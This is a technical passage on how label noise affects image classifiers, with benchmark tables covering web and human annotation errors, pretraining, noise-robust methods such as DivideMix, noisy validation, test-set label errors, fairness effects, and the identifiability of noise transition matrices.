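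Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images of deer, and 300 of them are labelled "horse". If the errors are random, about 30% of the labels are wrong in every group of similar deer images. A network that follows the most common label in each group will still recognise all the deer.

Now suppose that 250 of the deer look like moose, and that workers labelled 225 of these "horse", along with 75 of the 750 ordinary deer. The total is still 300 errors, so this row of T is unchanged, but most of the moose-like deer are now labelled "horse". A network that follows the majority will misclassify all 250 moose-like deer and recognise only 75% of deer overall. A network that copies individual labels will recognise 70% in both cases, so following the majority now gains only five percentage points.

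The clusters of deer labelled "horse" in CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. Lim and colleagues found that such a cluster tends to be mislabelled as the class whose images it most resembles. They also found that the human labels in one of the "random" sets lowered accuracy by up to six points more than artificial labels with the same T.

The gap on CIFAR-100 was only 1.2 points. Wei and colleagues detected that human errors depended on the image in only about half of the 100 classes, so the human errors there resemble the artificial ones more closely. Some labels counted as errors are also defensible. For example, many workers chose "man" for a photograph of a man holding a flatfish, where the official label is "flatfish".

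### The cost of errors from image searches

Jiang and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure how accuracy falls as the share of wrong web labels rises. They started with two datasets with trusted labels, Mini-ImageNet (small images from 100 ImageNet classes) and Stanford Cars (8,144 training photographs of 196 car models). They collected images for these classes through Google and had three to five people check each one. They then replaced some of the original images with wrongly labelled ones from the web, at ten noise levels from 0% to 80%. For comparison, they created symmetric noise by changing the labels of original images at random.

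The table shows the results for networks trained from scratch at five of the ten levels. Each cell gives the peak accuracy during training, followed by the final accuracy, both as percentages.

| Noise rate | Mini-ImageNet, symmetric | Mini-ImageNet, web | Stanford Cars, symmetric | Stanford Cars, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1 / 72.8 | 70.9 / 68.5 | 90.5 / 89.9 | 90.8 / 90.8 |
| 20% | 63.0 / 58.0 | 68.3 / 60.3 | 69.9 / 69.0 | 84.9 / 84.7 |
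| 40% | 56.9 / 43.5 | 64.5 / 54.7 | 40.4 / 37.2 | 77.4 / 76.9 |
| 60% | 44.6 / 26.0 | 57.6 / 49.0 | 9.1 / 6.8 | 66.2 / 66.2 |
| 80% | 25.9 / 14.0 | 48.8 / 39.8 | 3.1 / 1.3 | 43.3 / 43.0 |

Jiang and colleagues found the peak accuracies by testing the network on clean labels throughout training, which someone with only noisy labels cannot do. The peaks are therefore what a network could reach if training stopped at exactly the right time, while the final figures are its accuracy when training continues.

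Web errors did much less damage than symmetric ones. In their summary of the work, *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels*, Jiang and Yang (2020) highlight Stanford Cars, where accuracy at 60% noise was 66% with web errors and 9% with symmetric ones.

The final accuracies for Mini-ImageNet with symmetric noise are close to those the formula predicts. With clean labels, the network reached only 72.8%. Multiplying this by 1 − ε gives 58.2%, 43.7%, 29.1% and 14.6% at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% noise, and the measured values are 58.0%, 43.5%, 26.0% and 14.0%. With web errors, the same calculation gives values that are far too low. At 60% noise it gives 27.4%, but the network reached 49.0%.

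On Stanford Cars, symmetric noise reduced accuracy more than the formula predicts. At 60% noise, the formula gives 36%, but the final accuracy was 6.8%. The dataset has only about 42 photographs of each car model, so about 17 with correct labels remain. That may be too few for a network to learn the differences between similar cars when the other labels are random. But the number of correct labels cannot be the whole explanation, because the web version also had about 17 correctly labelled photographs per car model, and the network trained on it reached 66.2%.

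The wrongly labelled images came from the web, while most of the correctly labelled ones came from the original datasets, so a network might have learned to tell the two sources apart. Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment using only web images, both correctly and wrongly labelled. Accuracy again varied much less across the noise levels than with symmetric noise.

### Why web errors seem milder and human errors harsher

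Web errors lower test accuracy less than artificial noise does in one benchmark, while human errors lower it more than artificial noise does in the other. These results are compatible because the two studies compare different kinds of errors with different kinds of artificial noise.

Many of the wrong images in the web benchmark are open-set noise, such as flies returned by a search for "ladybug". A fly labelled "ladybug" takes the place of a useful training image, but the test set contains no flies, so the network never has to classify one. The label is also partly informative, since a fly looks more like a ladybug than a bus does. With symmetric noise, a real ladybug might be labelled "bus", which contradicts the labels of the other ladybugs.

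Rolnick and colleagues found some support for this explanation. They added randomly labelled images from three sources to CIFAR-10. Images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, lowered accuracy by about half as much as images from CIFAR-10 itself. Images of random noise did not noticeably lower it.

In the human-labelled version of CIFAR-10, every image belongs to one of the ten classes, so every mislabelled image shows a class that also appears in the test set. The artificial noise in that study is also milder than symmetric noise in one respect, because the true label usually remains much more common than any other label in every group of similar images, which is not the case with the human errors.

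Jiang and colleagues did not compare web errors with artificial errors that confuse the same classes at the same rates, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes. A typical scraped dataset probably contains both kinds of error. A portrait of Watkin Tench in a class of fish is like the fly labelled "ladybug", while hoodies that sellers list as jackets are more like the deer labelled "horse". The noise rate alone does not show how many errors are of each kind.

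### Starting from a pretrained network

Many practitioners do not train a network from scratch. They take one that has already learned from another large dataset and continue training it on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues repeated their experiments with a network pretrained on ImageNet. The table again gives peak and final accuracy in percent. (One of the original tables for Stanford Cars has the wrong caption, but its averages match the fine-tuning results in the main text.)

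| Noise rate | Mini-ImageNet, symmetric | Mini-ImageNet, web | Stanford Cars, symmetric | Stanford Cars, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.1 / 83.3 | 84.7 / 82.6 | 91.2 / 90.6 | 91.0 / 90.7 |
| 20% | 83.5 / 74.0 | 82.9 / 76.1 | 81.3 / 78.2 | 86.9 / 86.2 |
| 40% | 81.6 / 61.0 | 80.7 / 74.0 | 69.3 / 56.8 | 82.2 / 81.4 |
| 60% | 80.5 / 40.9 | 78.6 / 70.3 | 47.5 / 32.8 | 73.2 / 71.4 |
| 80% | 76.1 / 19.7 | 76.3 / 64.6 | 16.1 / 10.8 | 60.0 / 57.7 |

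Pretraining raised accuracy at every noise level above zero. On Stanford Cars, it raised peak accuracy from 9.1% to 47.5% with 60% symmetric noise, and from 66.2% to 73.2% with 60% web noise. Among seven network designs, the ones more accurate on ImageNet also tended to be more accurate after fine-tuning on web noise, with correlations of 0.91 on Mini-ImageNet and 0.88 on Stanford Cars.

The Mini-ImageNet results probably overstate the benefit. The dataset's 100 classes come from ImageNet, so the pretrained network had already learned them from much more accurate labels. Stanford Cars is a fairer test because the network had to use the noisy data to learn most of what distinguishes the 196 car models.

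Pretraining also does not stop a network from fitting wrong labels. On Mini-ImageNet with 60% symmetric noise, accuracy fell from a peak of 80.5% to 40.9% by the end of training. *Robust Learning at Noisy Labeled Medical Images* (Xue, Dou and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar loss for an ImageNet network fine-tuned to distinguish benign from malignant skin lesions. To imitate wrong diagnoses, the researchers swapped the labels of the images that were hardest for another classifier. Accuracy on 600 test images fell from 86.3% with the original labels to 82.6% at 5% noise, 75.2% at 20% and 65.3% at 40%. Training error still fell to almost zero at every noise level.

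One can instead leave the pretrained network unchanged and train only a simple classifier on its output. *Label Noise* tests this on the human-labelled CIFAR data with a linear classifier, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of its inputs.

| Input to the linear classifier | CIFAR-10, majority vote (9% noise) | CIFAR-10, worst label (40%) | CIFAR-100 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 40.7% | 38.4% | 16.6% |
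| ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet | 89.2% | 85.3% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-50 pretrained on unlabelled CIFAR images | 91.8% | 87.8% | 58.0% |
| DINOv2 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 83.2% |

DINOv2 is a large vision model trained on images without class labels. A linear classifier trained on its features from the 40% noise set reached 95.7% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for the 34-layer network that Wei and colleagues trained on clean labels.

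In every row, the linear classifier lost only two to four points of accuracy when noise rose from 9% to 40%. A linear classifier has too few parameters to fit thousands of individual labels, so it mostly has to follow the majority. This does not make it accurate, and on raw pixels its accuracy was low even at 9% noise. It does well on DINOv2 features because they already place most pictures of the same class close together, so a simple classifier can separate the classes.

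### How much noise-robust training recovers

Researchers have also designed many training methods to limit the damage from wrong labels. Wei and colleagues tested about 20 of them on their human labels, and this table shows a selection.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, worst label | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 92.9% | 77.7% | 76.7% | 55.5% |
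| Forward correction | 93.0% | 79.8% | 76.2% | 57.0% |
| Co-teaching | 93.4% | 83.8% | 73.5% | 60.4% |
| ELR | 93.5% | 83.6% | 72.8% | 58.9% |
| ELR+ | 95.4% | 91.1% | 78.6% | 66.7% |
| DivideMix | 95.4% | 92.6% | 76.9% | 71.1% |

Forward correction, which adjusts the loss using an estimate of T, gained only two points on the worst labels, perhaps because one matrix cannot describe errors that depend on the image. Co-teaching trains two networks at once. Each network selects the examples with the lowest loss in a batch and passes them to the other for training. This relies on the small-loss rule, the assumption that low-loss examples usually have correct labels. ELR is the early-learning regularisation described earlier, and ELR+ adds a second network and stronger augmentation.

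DivideMix also starts with the small-loss rule, but it keeps the suspicious images and trains on pseudo-labels in place of their original labels. It also uses mixup, an augmentation that blends two images and their labels, so the network rarely trains on the same combination of image and label twice.

On the worst labels, DivideMix reached 92.6%, almost the same as standard training on clean labels. This comparison slightly understates the loss from wrong labels, because DivideMix also improves accuracy when the labels are clean. Compared with its own result on clean labels, it lost 2.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.8 on CIFAR-100. The Papers With Code 2 leaderboard *Image Classification on CIFAR-10N-Worst* lists 96.2% for ProMix, a later method from 2022.

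These gains do not always carry over to web errors. Jiang and colleagues developed MentorMix, which combines mixup with a preference for low-loss examples. For networks trained from scratch on Mini-ImageNet with 40% noise, it raised the peak accuracy from 56.9% to 70.4% when the errors were symmetric, but only from 64.5% to 66.0% when they came from the web. On Stanford Cars with 40% web noise, MentorMix reached 81.0%, while standard training with well-tuned dropout reached 84.0%.

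A possible reason is that web errors look more like correct examples. A bus labelled "ladybug" tends to have a high loss early in training, so the small-loss rule can exclude it, but a beetle labelled "ladybug" may have a lower loss than an unusual photograph of a real ladybug.

The published figures may also be higher than most users would achieve. Jiang and colleagues tried several settings for each method at every noise level and reported the highest accuracy on clean labels. They found that choosing settings carefully could decide whether a method performed well or badly, but someone with only noisy labels would have to choose them without being able to measure accuracy on clean labels.

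## Why training and validation scores do not show the damage

Someone who trains a network on scraped images usually tracks its accuracy on the training set and on held-out validation images. Both scores measure how often the network's predictions match the given labels, so if a photo of a dog is labelled "cat", predicting "dog" lowers the score.

### Training accuracy

A network that predicted the true class of every training image would have a training accuracy of 1 − ε, because it would disagree with every wrong label. A network can score higher only by fitting some of the wrong labels. Baygorrea and Gomes's networks, for example, fitted nearly all the wrong labels while becoming less accurate on clean test images. Training accuracy approaches 100% in such a run, just as it would with clean labels.

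A training accuracy well below 100% is also hard to interpret. The network may be too small for the task, training may have stopped too early, or augmentation may have made individual labels hard to fit. The low score may also be a good sign, if the dataset is so large that the network cannot fit the wrong labels.

### What a noisy validation score means

A network does not train on the validation images, so it cannot have memorised their labels. Its score still depends on the noise rate as well as on its clean accuracy, A. With symmetric noise and c classes, the prediction matches the label if both are correct, or if both happen to be the same wrong class:

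noisy accuracy = A·(1 − ε) + (1 − A)·ε/(c − 1)

With ten classes, a validation accuracy of 60% could come from any of these combinations:

| Noise rate ε | Clean accuracy A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 20% | 74% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 40% | 100% |

Without knowing ε, the owner of the dataset cannot tell whether the network is perfect and the labels are poor, or the reverse.

### What noisy labels can still decide

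Chen, Ye and colleagues proved that the best possible classifier still gets the highest expected score on noisy labels. The two main conditions are that the noise is class-conditional and that the matrix T has a dominant diagonal, meaning that within each true class the correct label is more common than any single wrong one. The second condition can hold even when most labels are wrong. With ten classes and symmetric noise, it holds at any noise rate below 90%.

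The proof is short. Let C_ij be the probability that the classifier predicts class j for an image of class i. Under class-conditional noise, the prediction and the label are independent once the true class is fixed, so

noisy accuracy = Σ_i P(Y=i) Σ_j T_ij·C_ij

For each true class, the inner sum is a weighted average of the entries in one row of T, with the classifier's predictions as the weights. It is largest when the classifier always predicts the true class, because that puts all the weight on the largest entry, T_ii. The maximum is therefore 1 − ε, and only a perfect classifier reaches it.

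The theorem also says that a classifier's clean accuracy approaches 100% as its noisy accuracy approaches this maximum. The shortfall is

(1 − ε) − noisy accuracy = Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} P(Y=i)·(T_ii − T_ij)·C_ij

Predicting class j for an image of class i therefore lowers the expected score by T_ii − T_ij, compared with a full point if the labels were clean. In the invented collection of cats, dogs and chickens, mistaking a dog for a cat lowers the expected score by 0.68 − 0.30 = 0.38, because many dogs are labelled "cat". Mistaking a chicken for a cat lowers it by 0.92 − 0.05 = 0.87.

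These unequal costs can put imperfect classifiers in the wrong order:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Expected noisy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 78.8% |
| Mistakes 10% of dogs for cats | 97% | 77.7% |
| Mistakes 10% of chickens for cats | 98% | 77.1% |

The theorem guarantees that the perfect classifier ranks first, but it doesn't determine the order of the other two, and in practice every candidate is imperfect. Symmetric noise doesn't change the order, because every mistake lowers expected noisy accuracy by the same amount, but it does shrink the gaps between classifiers. With ten classes and 40% noise, a 9-point gap in clean accuracy becomes a 5-point gap in noisy accuracy.

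A real validation set is also only a sample. For a classifier chosen in advance and n random validation images, Chen, Ye and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured noisy accuracy overstates the expected noisy accuracy by no more than

√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 images and δ = 0.01, this is 0.048, so there is a 99% chance that the score is at most 4.8 percentage points too high.

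The 4.8-point margin applies to accuracy on noisy labels. Under the symmetric noise just described, it corresponds to 8.6 points of clean accuracy. It also applies to a single classifier. Choosing the highest scorer among 50 models makes it more likely that the chosen model scored well by chance. Applying the same inequality to all 50, in both directions, gives a margin of 6.8 points. Typical errors are smaller than these worst-case limits, but 1,000 noisy labels may not be enough to distinguish two models of similar quality.

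A noisy validation set can support a reasonable choice between models if the label errors are class-conditional, but its scores do not measure the chosen model's true accuracy.

### When validation rewards a mistake

The theorem does not apply if the wrong labels follow a visible pattern. Suppose 10% of the images in a dataset share a recognisable feature and always have the same wrong label, in both the training and validation sets. One model learns this mistake, and another classifies every image correctly.

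| Model | Accuracy on noisy validation labels | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the mistake | 100% | 90% |
| Always predicts the true class | 90% | 100% |

Anyone choosing by validation score would pick the worse model, and adding more validation images from the same source would make that choice more certain. The ceiling of 1 − ε does not hold here, because the model that copies the mistake scores 100% even though the noise rate is 10%.

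The errors do not have to be this consistent. In the earlier example of 1,000 deer, workers labelled 225 of the 250 moose-like deer "horse", along with 75 of the 750 ordinary ones. A model that classifies every deer correctly matches 700 of these labels. A model that predicts "horse" for all the moose-like deer and "deer" for the rest matches 225 + 675 = 900, although it misclassifies a quarter of the animals. The matrix T does not reveal this problem, because 70% of the deer have the correct label and the diagonal is dominant.

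Inouye and colleagues (2017), cited in *crowd-hpo* (Herde, Lührs and colleagues, 2025), found that ordinary validation can mislead when label errors are systematic and concentrated in certain parts of the data. To address this, they added artificial errors to the training labels, based on an estimate of the noise, and left the validation labels unchanged. This penalises models that fit spurious patterns and improved on standard cross-validation, but it requires a reasonable estimate of the noise.

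### How noisy validation performs in practice

Validation on noisy labels works well when the errors are artificial and class-conditional. Chen, Ye and colleagues set aside 5,000 training images with noisy labels from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and used them to choose which epoch's network to keep. The table shows accuracy on clean test images after standard training with strong augmentation.

| Dataset and noise | Last epoch | Epoch chosen with noisy labels |
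|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 86.3% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 74.2% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 59.2% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 56.0% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 51.1% | 54.5% |

Choosing the epoch with noisy validation labels also guarded against outright failures. With a training loss called DMI and 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged only 41.6% at the last epoch, with large differences between runs, but 91.1% at the chosen epochs. On CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise and no augmentation, however, the chosen epoch was about one percentage point less accurate than the last.

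Chen, Ye and colleagues also tested Clothing1M, whose label errors come from sellers' descriptions. They used 14,000 hand-checked labels to choose the epoch in one experiment and 14,000 keyword labels in another. Standard training reached 69.0% accuracy when they chose with the checked labels and 69.1% with the keyword labels. But they only fine-tuned a pretrained network for ten epochs, and the last epoch was one point worse than the chosen one, so even a poor choice would have lowered accuracy very little.

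A more demanding comparison comes from Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*. They applied standard training and ten noise-robust methods to seven medical datasets and recorded three test accuracies for each: at the best epoch, at the epoch with the highest noisy validation accuracy, and on average over the last few epochs. Finding the best epoch requires the test labels, so that figure is higher than anyone could expect to achieve in practice. These are some of the results for standard training, averaged over three runs:

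| Dataset | Noise | Best epoch | Chosen with noisy labels | Last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (bowel tissue) | 50% symmetric | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| PathMNIST (bowel tissue) | 50% instance-dependent | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 90% instance-dependent | 17.4% | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| DRTiD (retinas) | Real | 61.5% | 59.4% | 46.4% |
| Kaggle DR+ (retinas) | Real | 70.7% | 67.2% | 65.6% |
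| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Real | 43.1% | 34.3% | 37.1% |

With 50% artificial noise, choosing the epoch with the best score on noisy validation data gave an accuracy within one point of the best. With 90% noise on BloodMNIST, the same method gave an accuracy of 2.8%, far worse than guessing. The theorem's second condition fails here because only about a tenth of the labels were correct, and the wrong ones tended to be the classes that another classifier had rated most plausible. A network could therefore raise its validation score by predicting those wrong classes.

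The results on real errors were mixed. In DRTiD, community health workers supplied the noisy labels and a panel of experts supplied the clean ones. Choosing an epoch with the noisy validation labels gained 13 points over the last epochs and came close to the best epoch. On CheXpert, whose noisy labels come from a program that reads radiology reports, the chosen epoch was 2.8 points worse than the last epochs and 8.8 points worse than the best. The 2.8-point gap is no larger than the variation between runs, so it does not show that noisy validation did harm, but noisy validation evidently failed to find the better epochs. One possible reason, which Ma and colleagues did not test, is that the program made the same mistakes on the validation images as on the training images.

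Noisy validation beat the last epochs in 20 of 33 cases, which covered all eleven training methods on the three datasets with real errors. It gained as much as 13 points and never lost more than 3, so using it is better than training to the end, even though it does not always help.

Practitioners also use validation scores to choose settings such as the learning rate. Herde and colleagues tested this practice with 13 methods for learning from labels given by several crowd workers, on five datasets of music, images and text, each with seven versions of the labels. For each method they tried 50 combinations of settings, scored them by cross-validation (training on four fifths of the data and validating on the remaining fifth, in rotation), and tested the combination with the best score on clean labels.

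Choosing settings with the true labels gave the best results on average, but choosing them with the noisy labels gave results that were fairly close. Both did much better than the default settings. A simple majority vote of the workers was useful for scoring, but averaging the rankings from several scoring rules was more reliable.

Herde and colleagues summarise these results as ranks, which show the order of the approaches but not how many points separate them. Their data also differ from a typical scraped collection. Between 20 and 203 people labelled each dataset, so some of their errors probably cancelled out. For the images and one of the text datasets, they kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only a small network on its output, which limits how much training can distort the model. The study is good evidence for tuning on crowd labels, but weaker evidence for tuning on labels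 from a single search engine or program.

The choice of settings also changed which training method performed best. On a collection of Reuters news articles, the crowd-layer method ranked first with default settings but fifth after tuning with clean labels. Another method, madl, rose from ninth to first. A published ranking of noise-robust methods may therefore depend on how the settings were chosen.

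### Wrong labels in test sets

Researchers usually treat the test labels of well-known benchmarks as correct. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) checked ten of these test sets. Confident learning, an algorithm that looks for likely label errors, flagged suspicious examples, and five online workers reviewed each one. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, the workers rejected about half of the flagged labels.

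The confirmed errors averaged 3.3% of the labels. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 5.85% for CIFAR-100 and 5.83% for the ImageNet validation set, which often serves as a test set. QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million sketches, had an estimated 10.12%. These are minimum estimates, because nobody checked the examples the algorithm had not flagged.

For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues then asked experts to review 1,934 images, about half of them flagged. The experts found a problem with 16% of the unflagged labels, which raises the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. However, in more than half of those problems, the given label and another one were both valid. Counting only labels that do not fit the image at all gives about 9%, which is closer to the roughly 12% that Volkov and colleagues found when they rechecked the whole set in 2026.

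Correcting the label errors barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet networks, but it greatly changed their ranking on the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a new label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on these images with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues found the same trend among 13 networks on CIFAR-10.

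None of these networks had trained on the test images, so NASNet cannot have memorised their labels. It had apparently learned patterns in ImageNet labellers' mistakes, much like the model above that scores 100% by copying a mistake. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks can learn such patterns more closely. They add that researchers may have favoured designs that scored well on the original labels, including the wrong ones.

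The comparison may exaggerate the effect. The search for errors in ImageNet used predictions from ResNet-50, and an image entered this group only if the workers preferred the class suggested by the search. This selection favours networks whose predictions resemble ResNet-50's, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 took the top two places. Even so, NASNet's predictions matched the wrong labels more often than any other network's.

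To see when such errors would affect the overall ranking, Northcutt and colleagues randomly removed correctly labelled images from the test set, raising the share of mislabelled ones, and scored the networks on the corrected labels. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 once the originally mislabelled images made up about 9% of the test set, up from 2.9%. On CIFAR-10, the small network VGG-11 overtook the larger VGG-19 after an increase of about five percentage points. A ranking can therefore depend on a small share of the test images. They did not retrain the networks on noisier data, so the experiment does not show how large and small networks would compare after training on a scraped dataset.

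### Losses that an average hides

Even with correct validation labels, an overall score can hide serious failures. Suppose a rare dog breed makes up 0.1% of a dataset. A validation set of 1,000 images contains about one such dog, so if the network gets the breed wrong every time, the score falls by about 0.1 percentage points, far too little to distinguish from chance variation.

Liu (2021) shows in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* that memorising wrong labels raises the overall error more when similar images are common in the training set, because the mistake affects more new images. For an image that appears once among n training examples, the increase is on the order of 1/n, or about 0.002 percentage points for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10.

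Errors on rare images are also harder to repair. One standard method, loss correction, uses the known or estimated noise rates to adjust the training loss. In Liu's model, a network that memorises l labels for similar images predicts each class as often as it appears among those labels. Suppose there are two classes and each label has a probability e of being wrong. If a share p of the labels are correct, loss correction changes the probability of predicting the true class from p to

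(p − e) / (1 − 2e)

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. For e = 0.3 and 100 similar images, about 70 labels will be correct, and the correction raises the probability from 0.7 to 1. With only three similar images, there is a 22% chance that at least two labels are wrong. If exactly two are, the correction lowers the probability of the true class from 0.33 to 0.08. The method pushes the prediction towards the majority, which is usually right for common images but often wrong for rare ones. The average score can therefore improve while predictions for some rare images get worse.

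In Ma and colleagues' medical benchmark, Co-teaching had an overall accuracy of about 73% on the skin-lesion dataset DermaMNIST with 20% noise, but it never recognised two of the seven kinds of lesion. Correctly labelled examples of those rare classes had such high losses that the small-loss rule excluded them all early in training. On Kaggle DR+, Co-teaching had an overall accuracy of about 62% but failed completely on four of the five grades of eye disease.

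Label errors can also fall mainly on one group of people. In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) studied this with 15 tables of records, such as health surveys and census data, and 22 kinds of model that answer yes-or-no questions. They changed labels with a probability of 30% within one subgroup, mostly in one direction, which made about 7% of all labels in a typical dataset wrong. In the hypertension data, for instance, they changed some "yes" labels to "no" only for people living in poverty.

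One fairness measure compares how often a model recognises true "yes" cases in different groups. If it finds 90% of the cases in one group and 60% in another, the gap is 0.30. The label errors increased this gap by 0.216 on average, but overall performance fell only sometimes. For one neural network, AUROC hardly changed on the income and public health insurance datasets, although the gaps grew substantially. On data about hospital deaths, AUROC fell sharply and the gaps changed little.

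In the unemployment data, accuracy stayed at about 97% with and without the added errors, while the gap between racial groups grew to as much as 0.79 for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Only about 3.5% of the people in this dataset were unemployed, so a model that answered "no" for everyone would be right about 96.5% of the time. A change in how well the models recognised the unemployed could therefore hardly have affected accuracy.

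Label errors can affect groups unequally even when they are random. When Jackson and colleagues randomly changed 30% of the labels in a dataset about colleges, one measure of the gap between veterans and non-veterans rose from 0.065 to 0.124 for a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. In other datasets, random errors reduced the gaps slightly.

Scoring each group separately can reveal these differences if someone has recorded each person's group and the validation labels are correct. If the validation labels come from the same source as the training labels, the predictions of a model that has learned to miss hypertension in poor patients will match records that miss it too.

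## What noisy labels alone cannot reveal

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine its value. With one noisy label per image and no further assumptions, neither the noise rate ε nor the transition matrix T is identifiable, because different combinations of true classes and labelling errors could have produced the same noisy labels.

### Different explanations for the same labels

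Consider a large group of blurry pictures that all look alike to a classifier. If x stands for their common appearance, the share of them with a given label is a mixture over the true classes:

p(label | x) = Σ_c p(label | x, true class c)·p(c | x)

The dataset's owner observes only the left-hand side. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, give an example with three classes, here called cat, dog and chicken. The labels are 25% "cat", 45% "dog" and 30% "chicken", and at least two explanations fit:

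| Explanation | True class | Share of pictures | P(label "cat") | P(label "dog") | P(label "chicken") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cat | 4/22 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| A | Dog | 13/22 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| A | Chicken | 5/22 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B | Cat | 4/30 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | Dog | 21/30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B | Chicken | 5/30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The arithmetic confirms that both give the same labels:

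| Label | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | (4×0.80 + 13×0.10 + 5×0.20)/22 = 0.25 | (4×0.70 + 21×0.20 + 5×0.10)/30 = 0.25 |
| "dog" | (4×0.15 + 13×0.60 + 5×0.30)/22 = 0.45 | (4×0.10 + 21×0.60 + 5×0.10)/30 = 0.45 |
| "chicken" | (4×0.05 + 13×0.30 + 5×0.50)/22 = 0.30 | (4×0.20 + 21×0.20 + 5×0.80)/30 = 0.30 |

The noise rate is 38.6% under A and 35.3% under B. It could also be zero, if the group really contains 25% cats, 45% dogs and 30% chickens. With more pictures, we could estimate the three percentages more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which explanation is right.

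Class-conditional noise narrows the possibilities, because a single matrix T has to explain every group of pictures in the dataset, but it still leaves more than one answer. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2021) points out that T can often be split into two successive steps, and that a model can attribute the first step to the pictures themselves and only the second to label noise. For example, if 80% of the labels on a group of photographs are "dog", all the photographs may show dogs, with 20% of the labels wrong. Or 90% may show dogs and 10% cats, with 12.5% of the labels in each class wrong, since 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.80.

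Noisy labels alone also cannot determine which class is which. With two classes, 80% noise looks the same as 20% noise with the class names swapped. Researchers usually rule this out by assuming that the correct label is the most common one in each true class, but that assumption fails for the sweaters in Clothing1M.

### How many labels per image would be enough

Several independent labels per image help because they also show how often labellers agree. Suppose labellers classify a group of similar pictures of cats and dogs. Under explanation A, half the pictures show cats and each label has a 20% chance of being wrong. Under explanation B, 36% show cats, and labellers mislabel 10% of the cats and 27.5% of the dogs.

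| Observation | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| One label is "cat" | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Two labels are both "cat" | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| Three labels are all "cat" | 26.0% | 27.6% |

Telling the two explanations apart takes at least three labels per picture, because three quantities are unknown: the share of cats and the two error rates. With n labels per picture, the shares of pictures with 0, 1, 2 and up to n "cat" labels sum to 1, so they provide only n independent numbers.

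For C classes, Nguyen and colleagues apply a theorem about mixtures and conclude that the problem is identifiable if and only if each example has at least 2C − 1 noisy labels. That means 3 labels for two classes, 19 for ten and 1,999 for the 1,000 classes of WebVision. WebVision would need 1,998 more labels for each of its 2.4 million images, or about 4.8 billion.

Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022) prove in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* that a much smaller number of independent labels, three, is necessary and sufficient to identify the transition matrix T for any number of classes. The proof assumes that the labels are "informative", meaning that T has full rank, so no row is a weighted sum of other rows.

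The two results differ in what they assume about T. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, connect them with a general formula. If every set of k rows is linearly independent, the required number of labels is

(2C − 1)/(k − 1), rounded up

Any two different rows of T are independent, so k is at least 2. When k = 2, the formula gives 2C − 1 labels. If all C rows are independent, it gives 3, and with 1,000 classes and k = 101, it gives 20. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher also prove that no smaller number works for every matrix with a given k. Having 2C − 1 labels is therefore enough for every possible pattern of errors, including those in which one class's labels look like a blend of other classes' labels. Three labels are enough if there are no such blends.

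Nguyen and colleagues object that it is unclear what full rank requires of an annotator. One simple condition is sufficient: T has full rank whenever annotators label more than half of each class correctly. Below that level it can fail, even if the correct label is still the most common one in each class:

| True class | P(label "cat") | P(label "dog") | P(label "chicken") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
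| Dog | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Chicken | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The dog row is the average of the other two, so three labels may not be enough here.

Both results require the labels to be independent once the picture and its true class are fixed. They also describe what could be determined with unlimited data. Three labels on a single picture give little information about that picture's own error rates, so in practice an estimate has to combine labels from many pictures.

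The extra labels can also come from sources other than people. *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (2021) divides labelling functions into three groups and applies the same mathematics, treating each group as one annotator. For images with several labels, *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) uses two other labels on the same image as the additional annotators. Rules that search for similar phrases, or hashtags that users tend to add together, would violate the independence these methods need.

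### Anchor points

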